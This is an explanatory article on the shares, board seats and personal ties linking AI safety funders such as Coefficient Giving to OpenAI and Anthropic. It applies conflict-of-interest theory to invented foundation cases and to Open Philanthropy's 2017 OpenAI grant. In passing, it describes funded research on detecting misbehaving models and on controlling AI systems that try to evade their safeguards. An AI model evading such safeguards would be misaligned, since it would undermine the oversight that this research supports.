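# Ties between AI safety funders and frontier AI companies

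## Who funds AI safety, and how the funders and the companies came to be connected

AI safety philanthropy pays for research, policy work, the testing of AI systems and the training of specialists, with the aim of reducing the risks of advanced AI. Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI systems; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A few donors supply most of the philanthropy, and several of them have also owned shares in frontier companies, helped to govern them, or had close personal ties to their leaders. In an early and much-discussed case in 2017, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave OpenAI a grant, and Open Philanthropy's head joined OpenAI's board. Anthropic's shares may soon become a source of AI safety funding too, since people who grew rich on them have promised to give much of that wealth to charity.

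### What the money buys, and who gives it

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give more to AI safety than anyone else. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna sorted the grants into three kinds. Some pay for finding out what the newest systems can do, such as whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Others pay for safeguards, from methods of detecting a misbehaving model to think-tank work on regulation. The rest pay for recruiting and training people.

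Individual grants have become very large. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and a post from September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives some examples:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend;
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards;
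- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI.

Training grants also connect safety donors to AI companies, separately from any shareholding or board seat. Coefficient supports MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions that, by MATS's count, 80% of the programme's alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Safety donors have therefore helped to train some of the companies' staff.

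Still, the field is small by the standards of philanthropy. Coefficient estimated in the same post that donors spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. The field is also lopsided. The most detailed recent tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is itself a small funder. Manifund last updated it on 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

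| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Its own assets | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their staff | no figure | $100M |
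| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | Various | about $32M | about $138M |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed giving in 2025 and should supply about 54% in 2026. The drop is partly diversification, but the second-largest entry for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in a frontier AI company. Without that entry, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is also among the least certain in the table, because the foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

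Coefficient counts its own giving a little differently, at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Most of it still comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), a Coefficient staff member, expected their foundation alone to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, including $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

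### From Facebook shares to a grant

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Good Ventures is a private foundation, meaning a charity funded by one donor or a few. US law bars a private foundation from most financial dealings with its donors and managers, limits how much of any one business it may own, and requires it to file a public tax return that lists its grants.

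Good Ventures has no staff. Instead of hiring any, Tuna and Moskovitz partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. The joint project grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to mark a wider role as adviser to many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors still provide the smaller share of the money. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient's chief executive, Berger (2026), put their share at just over $200 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion across all causes, which also include global health and farm animal welfare.

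For a typical grant, a Coefficient Giving employee investigates an organisation and recommends a sum to whichever legal entity will pay. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, an advocacy organisation and several donor-advised funds. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains to grantees why their money may come from an entity they have never heard of.

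A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor makes an irrevocable gift, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants from the account over time. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2024) recommends these funds for their flexibility. They are also more private than foundations, because the host charity reports the grants from all its accounts together, so outsiders often cannot tell which donor a grant came from.

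There is little distance between Coefficient, which recommends grants, and Good Ventures, which decides whether to fund them. Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of Coefficient's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards. Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund work that Coefficient's staff favour. For instance, Coefficient has said that some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Still, Moskovitz's seats on both boards make it hard to treat his company ties as a purely private matter with no bearing on Coefficient.

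### Three other funders

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. For the 2025 round, twelve part-time evaluators (three of them anonymous) judged the applications and made recommendations to Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. They recommended about $34 million across 88 grants. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

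The Center for Emerging Risk Research began in 2019 as a Swiss nonprofit, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, and now goes by Macroscopic, or Macroscopic Ventures. It had around $200 million in assets when it became Polaris, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. It makes grants on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them. It also invests for profit, and its past investments include Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry.

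The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. It gave away money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran and that was itself a large shareholder in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Charities that had planned around the fund's promises lost money they were counting on, and some had to return grants they had already received, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalled in March 2026. (Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. The ties reach the press as well.)

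### The two companies, and what it means to own part of one

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise the money that large AI models require, and in 2025 it restructured again. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large stake in the business.

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get along. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended that day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion.

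Both businesses are now public benefit corporations. Such a company can earn profits and pay them to shareholders, but its charter names a public purpose, and its directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' returns. The law largely lets the directors decide how to do so.

Equity means ownership shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's. A young company raises money by selling new shares, which reduces the fraction that existing owners hold. This is called dilution. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but if the company sells 25 new shares to other people, that person owns 8%. The holder may still be richer, because later buyers often pay far more per share. An early investor's percentage of Anthropic in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to what that investor owns today.

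A funder's financial stake in a company can also be separate from its influence over the company. Holders of voting shares help choose the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and has the final say on major decisions. Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value without that power, so a funder can stand to gain a great deal from a company and have no say in how it is run. A board observer can attend board meetings and speak but not vote, and may own no shares or have any other money at stake.

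### A small field that shared a philosophy

The donors and the company founders turned out to be the same few dozen people, or their friends, mostly because hardly anyone else was interested. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when, as Tuna recalled, the field was small and most people found the risks speculative. Berger, who joined to research global public health, was a bit sceptical at first too. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026), Berger described the original reasoning as a bet on something improbable that would have enormous consequences.

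That reasoning is characteristic of effective altruism, a philanthropic and social movement that tries to use evidence and careful argument to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Its adherents compare causes that most donors would never consider together, such as malaria nets, factory farming and the risk of human extinction. Coefficient compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much difference more money would make.

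The second criterion, neglectedness, explains much of how the ties formed. A funder who looks for causes that few people work on will soon know most of the people who do. Among people who shared the same worry about powerful AI, some decided to study the danger from outside, while others concluded that somebody was going to build the technology and that it had better be someone careful. People could stay friends despite disagreeing about this, and a donor could sympathise with both views.

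The overlap is clearest at Anthropic. Nolan reported that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Transformer found that Dario Amodei and two senior colleagues, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, had publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

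These ties do not make effective altruism a membership organisation that gives orders. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from it, and Berger defends its aim but concedes that the label carries "a lot of baggage". Some prominent safety researchers broke openly with Anthropic in the months before it went public. But the funders have changed less than the fame of AI might suggest, and most of the money still comes from people who have long known one another. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and few donors new to the cause had joined them.

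### The main ties, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Open Philanthropy recommends a grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, then its head, joins OpenAI's board.
- 2017: Karnofsky marries Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario works at OpenAI.
- 2021: Tallinn leads Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million; Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invest, according to the EA Forum.
- 2021: Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joins it.
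- 2022: Bankman-Fried leads Anthropic's second round, of $580 million; FTX and its Future Fund collapse in November.
- 2023: Anthropic announces its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that can come to elect a majority of its board.
- 2023: OpenAI's board, Toner included, dismisses Altman, who returns within days; Toner then leaves the board.
- 2024: FTX's bankruptcy estate sells its Anthropic shares.
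- 2025: Karnofsky joins Anthropic's staff.
- 2025: OpenAI's restructuring leaves the OpenAI Foundation with a large stake in the company.
- Early 2026: Anthropic's seven founders are on record as pledging to give away 80% of their wealth.
- October 2026: Coefficient says that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.
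- 19 November 2026: Anthropic becomes a public company.

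## When a tie is a conflict of interest

Shares, board seats, friendships and marriages connect AI safety funders to frontier AI companies, and some of these ties are harmless. Deciding which ones are conflicts of interest requires a definition, but the term is fairly new and its meaning is not fully settled. Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case that used it in roughly the present sense to 1949, and they knew of no ordinary English dictionary with an entry before 1971. Much of the careful work since then concerns medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. That work applies fairly well to grantmaking, because grantmakers also make judgements that other people rely on and cannot easily check.

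### Two definitions

In 1993, Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, distinguished between primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose a professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients. Secondary interests are other things a person may want from a decision, including money, promotion, recognition and favours for friends or family. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) narrows this definition slightly by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the risk of undue influence is substantial.

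The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, drew on Thompson's work for a 2009 report. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, its committee defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will have undue influence on professional judgement or actions. "Undue" means that the secondary interest gets more weight than it should. Wanting money or recognition is usually fine in itself. Conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, although money may be no more corrupting than either.

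Michael Davis is a philosopher who has written about conflicts of interest since 1982. *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, Dudzinski's review of a book Davis co-edited, gives his standard view. A person has a conflict when a relationship requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they also have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly. For Davis, the harm is that their judgement becomes less reliable. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer who has the chance to join a committee that awards research money while also applying for some of it. The engineer might mark rivals down, or might "bend over backward" to be fair and mark them too generously, and cannot tell by introspection which is happening.

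The two accounts agree about doctors, who always exercise judgement for a patient, but can differ about donors. A donor who gives personal money is arguably exercising judgement for nobody else, so on Davis's definition there may be no conflict, however many shares the donor owns. Thompson's definition fits more easily, provided the donor has taken on a role with a purpose, such as directing a safety programme. This difference mostly disappears when the donor gives through a foundation, because the money belongs to a charity, the law grants the charity tax relief for serving the public, and whoever directs the money is exercising judgement on the charity's behalf.

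### Whether an "apparent" conflict is a real one

Thompson thinks a conflict of interest arises from a person's situation and exists whether or not they give in to it. People accused of having one often answer that they would never let money sway them, which he thinks misses the point. Rules are based on circumstances because outsiders usually cannot find out what motivated a decision, and an inquiry thorough enough to settle it would be intolerably intrusive.

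He rejects, for the same reason, the common advice to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. He argues that every conflict is a matter of appearances, because the concept exists for people who cannot see the decision-maker's motives. Distinguishing "apparent" from "actual" conflicts suggests that nothing is wrong until judgement has been compromised, which is a different and worse problem. A loose notion of appearance also lets badly informed people raise suspicions about proper conduct.

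Other authorities still use the word "appearance". The US government's Office of Research Integrity counts a relationship as a conflict if it affects a researcher's objectivity or merely appears to. Davis uses "appearance" more narrowly, for an impression of conflict that more information would dispel. He still thinks professionals should take it seriously, because a false impression can do as much harm as a true one if people learn the facts too late.

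In a third usage, from the philosopher Thomas Carson's *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), a conflict depends on the difficulty a person has in carrying out official duties. Someone wholly indifferent to a cousin has no such difficulty when the cousin's interests are at stake, so Carson calls that conflict apparent and not actual.

Much of this disagreement is about labels, but the labels matter when a funder defends itself. Suppose a newspaper reports that a foundation owns shares in a frontier company, but the foundation sold them all last year. Davis would call this an apparent conflict, and the foundation can resolve it by showing the record of the sale. Now suppose the foundation does own the shares and has an excellent record of grants. On both Thompson's and Davis's accounts, it would be a mistake to call this conflict "merely apparent", because the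 good record does not remove the interest that could interfere with the next decision. Carson's version is harder for outsiders to apply, since it depends on what someone privately cares about.

### Bias, corruption, capture and agreement

Bias is an actual tilt in judgement. A funder can be biased towards a company without having financial or personal ties to it, perhaps because its staff read the same books as the company's founders, and large shareholdings don't necessarily stop a funder from judging the company fairly. Corruption goes further than bias. Davis, quoted by Carson, says that a bribe generally creates at least disloyalty and at worst a crime, whereas the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest. Regulatory capture happens to government, when rules or regulators come to serve an industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. A conflicted funder could contribute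 to capture by paying for biased policy work, but it could also have no effect on any rule.

Agreement alone is the easiest of these to mistake for a conflict of interest. A safety funder and a frontier company may both favour a law on reporting AI accidents, each for its own reasons. In *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, a study of five large American foundations, Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011) acknowledge that relationships between institutions can be beneficial when their agendas coincide, but see a possible conflict when their agendas differ. If the funder owns shares in the company, however, it has a conflict even if its support for the law is sincere, and outsiders can no longer tell whether it supports the law on the merits.

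Some recent frameworks blur this line by treating convictions as interests. *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines* lists religious belief as an example of an interest, but sensibly adds that an interest does not necessarily imply a conflict. This caveat matters in AI safety, where most people took up the work because of strong beliefs about the technology. If those beliefs alone created a conflict, nearly everyone in the field would have one and the term would be of little use.

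Duties can also conflict. Someone who heads a foundation and sits on a company's board has obligations to both. The National Academies committee called a conflict between two primary interests a "conflict of obligation", because neither duty is improper. Davis and Johnston point out that lawyers call it a conflict of interest when the duties are to two clients. Part of the disagreement over board seats is therefore about what to call the conflict.

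### How serious a conflict is

Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others, and the National Academies committee judged their severity by the same six factors as Thompson. The first three factors in the table concern how likely undue influence is, and the last three concern how much harm it could do. The examples in the right-hand column apply the factors to AI safety.

| Factor | What makes a conflict worse | Example for a safety funder |
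|---|---|---|
| Value of the secondary interest | A large gain relative to the person's income or the institution's budget | Shares worth several years of grants |
| Scope of the relationship | A long or close association | Years on a company's board, compared with one small grant |
| Discretion | Wide freedom to decide | A principal who can refuse any grant without giving reasons |
| Value of the primary interest | A more important duty at risk | Preventing catastrophic harm from AI |
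| Scope of the consequences | Effects on many people or a whole field | A funder on which most of the field depends |
| Accountability | Little independent review | No outsider who examines rejected applications |

The committee gave no formula for combining these factors, and said that what counts as undue is a matter of judgement. Small sums can matter too, since research on gifts suggests that they influence people without their noticing. Even so, the largest AI safety funders do badly on several of the factors. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money, so a distorted judgement there would affect far more organisations than the same error at a small fund.

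Thompson warns that reviewers are better at checking particular projects than the direction of a whole research enterprise. In grantmaking, a funder may have a respectable reason for each of twenty refusals, but a reviewer who reads them one at a time may never notice that all twenty applicants were critics of the same company.

### People and institutions

An individual conflict belongs to a person, such as a grant officer who owns shares. An institutional conflict arises when an institution's finances could distort its decisions. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* also counts senior officials' personal holdings as a source of institutional conflict, because those officials act for the institution.

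Individual and institutional conflicts of interest often occur together. Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 in a gene-transfer trial run by a University of Pennsylvania institute. The institute's director, who was also the lead researcher, had founded the company that developed the treatment, and the university and several past and present officials had financial interests in the company. Replacing the director would not have removed the university's financial interest.

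Researchers know less about institutional conflicts. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications on them and found that many do not clearly separate the institution's interests from those of its staff. All but one discussed direct financial gains to the institution, but only about half gave an example of a non-financial interest, such as prestige. The review used a 2022 framework in which an institution's interest can bias a staff member only if that person knows about it.

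Institutional conflicts are also harder to manage. If one officer has a conflict, a colleague can usually take over the decision, but this doesn't work when the foundation itself owns the shares, because every colleague works for the shareholder. In health philanthropy, Stuckler and colleagues found that foundations' standard disclosure rules for employees did not always cover the endowment or appointments to the board.

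### When the funder bought the stake to serve its mission

In the textbook example of a conflict of interest, a doctor buys shares in a drug company to make money. A safety funder may have bought shares in a frontier company to help a careful developer compete, or accepted a board seat to press for caution. If so, it took on a secondary interest, the shares or the seat, to serve its primary interest in safety, so perhaps there was never a conflict.

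Medicine has a close parallel. The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation gave the drug company Vertex a total of $150 million for new treatments and later sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, according to Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*. The foundation's president, Bob Beall, told WHYY in *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* that nobody was profiting, because the money would go back to patients. He said the only conflict would be failing to make such investments. The ethicist Ezekiel Emanuel objected that the windfall came from the drug's very high price, which burdened the families the charity served. McCambridge reported the objection in *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation Makes 3 Billion in Eyebrow Raising Venture Philanthropy* and asked how sure those families could be that the foundation's ties were not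 working against them.

Beall's position is stronger than it may look. Suppose a safety foundation owns $1 billion of shares in a frontier company, and a campaign group asks it for $5 million to promote a licensing law. The grant would raise the law's chance of passing by five percentage points, and the law would cut the company's value by 10%, which would cost the foundation $100 million. The expected loss on the shares is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, so the grant's total expected cost is $10 million. The foundation would have spent all of that money on safety, so a conscientious officer ought to count it like any other cost to the programme. On this view, the foundation's only interest is safety, and it is making an ordinary trade-off between ways of pursuing it.

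The best reply uses the same arithmetic. A foundation without shares would pay $5 million for the same chance of the same law. The law's value to the public doesn't depend on who owns the company, yet the foundation with shares has to find the law twice as valuable before paying for it. This happens even without greed or self-deception. Real officers will also have a precise figure for the shares and only a rough guess at the law's benefits, which makes it easy to give the shares too much weight. Anyone who relies on the foundation's opinion of the law is getting an opinion that depends partly on its portfolio.

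The reply seems right that a conflict exists, because good reasons for buying the shares do not stop them from influencing later decisions. The National Academies committee recognized that the gains often do serve an institution's mission, and that serious conflicts can escape careful review because this argument is so plausible. Still, Beall's side has a good case for tolerating some conflicts. Thompson accepts that advancing a primary interest may require one, as when the inventor of a treatment is the only person who can help design a valid trial. A funder can reasonably claim that its stake was worth the risk, but then it has to weigh the risk and show that the benefit is real.

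### Four invented cases

A hypothetical foundation spends $50 million a year on AI safety. Ana founded it and has the final say on its grants. Someone connected with the foundation owns $100 million of shares in Larch, a frontier AI company. The foundation has received three grant applications: one from a laboratory that would test Larch's models and publish their failures, one from a group campaigning for a law that would slow Larch down, and one from a university that wants to improve hospital ventilation to protect against pandemics.

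In the first case Ana owns the shares and will keep the profits, so she has an individual conflict. Because she runs the foundation, it has an institutional conflict too. The conflict affects the first two applications but not the ventilation grant. It gives her a reason to favour whatever raises Larch's value, which usually means less scrutiny and weaker rules. It could also make her too keen on a law that would hurt Larch's rivals more than Larch. Or she might overcompensate and fund Larch's harshest critics to prove her independence.

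Next, suppose Ana has pledged to give all the profits to charity. She won't get richer if she keeps the promise, so the most familiar temptation is much weaker. But she still has reason to want Larch to do well, since its success determines how much she can give and perhaps how people remember her. Ana can make Beall's argument if the money will go to AI safety. But if it will go to an animal shelter, the profits do nothing for the foundation's safety mission, and her wish to help the animals becomes a secondary interest of its own. Her decisions on the same two applications could still be biased in the same direction, though probably less strongly.

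In the third case the foundation owns the shares and Ana owns none. The conflict is now institutional, and it affects every employee who knows that future budgets depend on Larch's share price. They have a reason to favour Larch even if they gain nothing personally, although a bigger programme does give its managers standing and job security. This bias can affect the foundation's strategy as well as single grants. Staff may find it easy to believe that Larch's success is good for safety because it is good for their own budget.

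In the final case, the shares belong to the wife of Ben, a grant officer who assesses applications for Ana. Ben has an individual conflict over the first two applications, but the foundation as a whole has none unless he is senior enough to act for it. Davis and Johnston describe a similar approach in law firms, where a newly married lawyer immediately reports the spouse's investments to the firm. On Carson's definition, the result depends partly on Ben's feelings. If he loves his wife or shares her money, he has a reason to favour Larch. If the marriage has ended bitterly and he wants her to lose her fortune, he has a conflict in the opposite direction, because Carson's definition also covers a desire to thwart someone's interests. If he is truly indifferent and they share no finances, the conflict is only apparent. The book that Dudzinski reviewed also contains a stricter test, by Martin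 and Gabard, under which a conflict exists if the interest would significantly threaten the duties of a typical person in the role. A typical husband cares whether his wife has $100 million, so Ben would have a conflict whatever he felt.

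## A grant that came with a board seat: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) published a long explanation of the grant because of its size and unusual structure. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could also spend it on making AI more capable, which was most of what it did at the time.

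OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research, close study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also wanted to bring OpenAI closer to outside researchers worried about AI risk, such as those at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

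Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, though it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. It was mainly paying for influence, so whether the $30 million was well spent depends a great deal on what Karnofsky could do with the board seat.

### The case for being close to OpenAI

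Open Philanthropy's argument had four main premises:

1. AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within 20 years, and work on its risks would matter most if it did.
2. In that case OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.
3. A funder that worked closely with OpenAI could influence it and learn from it.
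4. OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values, so the two organisations could talk productively even where they disagreed.

Open Philanthropy was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect, so the first premise did not have to be likely. On the second, it named only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly fitting its description of a leading laboratory, and Google already owned DeepMind. The argument depended mostly on the third premise. Open Philanthropy thought it very hard to plan for events ten or more years away, and expected that a place inside a leading laboratory would help it react to whatever happened.

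The last two premises are in some tension. A director from Open Philanthropy could change little if OpenAI's leaders already wanted what Open Philanthropy wanted, or if they wanted something so different that one vote would not matter much. A seat is most useful when the leaders are undecided and willing to listen, and Open Philanthropy described OpenAI in roughly those terms. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements, but would not have been surprised by new ones. Open Philanthropy was therefore betting that OpenAI's leaders would stay persuadable as the technology became more valuable.

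### Housemates and advisers

Near the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This was a good disclosure because it was specific, named everyone involved, and appeared with the announcement, so critics have been able to quote it ever since. (The shorter notice from Good Ventures gives the same terms and reasoning but omits the relationships.) However, the disclosure does not say what Open Philanthropy did about these ties or mention anyone stepping out of the decision.

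Open Philanthropy's reliance on its technical advisers matters more than the shared house. It wrote that it had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the advisers' views, and it consulted its advisers again while considering the grant, but it did not name them. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, two OpenAI employees helped make the case for funding OpenAI. Their opinion may well have been right, and in 2017 few people were better placed to give one. But a reader of the announcement could not tell how much of the case came from people with no stake in the outcome.

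Open Philanthropy also counted the ties as an advantage, since existing informal relationships would make it easier for the two organisations to talk. That seems true, but in a small field the people best able to give a funder access to an organisation are often those whose judgement the funder ought to discount.

Karnofsky's board seat also gave him conflicting obligations, and the conflict would have been sharpest in 2020, when the grant was due to end. An OpenAI director should want OpenAI to have money, while the head of a foundation should ask whether OpenAI still deserves it. One of Open Philanthropy's questions for renewal was whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI, so the organisation Karnofsky ran would in effect be judging his own work.

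### How much $30 million was to OpenAI

In 2017 the grant looked small next to OpenAI's reputed wealth. In a court filing against its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) said Musk had pledged $1 billion. By OpenAI's own totals, as Fortune (2024) reported them, Musk gave less than $45 million and everyone else gave more than $90 million. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made more figures public, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists many of the exhibits.

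| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Musk's pledge | $1 billion |
| Musk's actual donations to the nonprofit | Less than $45 million |
| Donations from everyone else | More than $90 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant | $30 million over three years |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2016 | About $13 million |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2017 | About $33 million |

If the $90 million includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied a little over a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised. One year's instalment equalled about 30% of OpenAI's 2017 revenue, though the revenue figures are imperfect because some of Musk's early gifts passed through another charity. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a July 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that expanding the laboratory's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 would cost at most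 $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Open Philanthropy's annual payment would have covered more than half of that total.

The grant became even more important five months after it was announced. In August 2017, Musk's money manager held back Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, then stepped in to cover salaries and operations. Open Philanthropy had been comfortable with the size of its grant partly because OpenAI had other large sources of money, but Musk, the largest of them, turned out to be unreliable.

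Funding a large share of OpenAI's budget should have given Karnofsky more leverage than a token donation would have. It also makes Open Philanthropy more responsible for what OpenAI did with the money.

### Four years on the board

The best evidence that Karnofsky used that leverage is an email to Musk from Shivon Zilis, his liaison to OpenAI. OpenAI's founders discussed moving to a for-profit structure in the summer and autumn of 2017, and on 22 September Zilis wrote that, according to Sam Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without firmly committing to it. Altman had mentioned $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* cited this as evidence that Open Philanthropy was unhappy with the change, which is a fair reading, although the account reached Musk third-hand.

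OpenAI says that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, preferred a for-profit but were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough. In the same email, Zilis reported that the two co-founders believed donations could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The $100 million on offer would have done much to settle that disagreement. But OpenAI raised just over $90 million in total from all donors except Musk, which suggests that the money never came.

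The for-profit plan did collapse that month, but Karnofsky probably had little to do with it. Musk had ended the talks on 20 September, two days before Zilis's email, after Brockman and Sutskever objected to how much control he wanted. Eighteen months later, in March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company inside the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Karnofsky was a director at the time, but his vote is not public. Under the term sheet that Altman circulated in August 2018, directors owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit, and investors were warned that the company might never make a profit. No published document connects Karnofsky with these terms, though a safety-minded director might well have pressed for them.

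The 2017 negotiations also show how little influence a seat on the nonprofit's board might have carried. Half a year after Karnofsky joined that board, the founders were designing a company that could have taken the important decisions away from it. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued over the new company in emails that included two of Musk's aides but not Karnofsky. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes one version of the plan, in which Musk would have appointed four members of a 12-member board and the other three founders would have had a seat each. Musk wanted to add allies and independent members later, but nobody reserved a place for Open Philanthropy.

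The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 added little about the board seat. The only exhibit that mentions Karnofsky in The Verge's list, which runs to 1 May, is Zilis's email. Karnofsky is not among the witnesses named in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Another exhibit concerns Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. In June 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested Moskovitz as one of five people to govern the new laboratory, and Musk agreed. It is unclear whether Moskovitz knew of the idea. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

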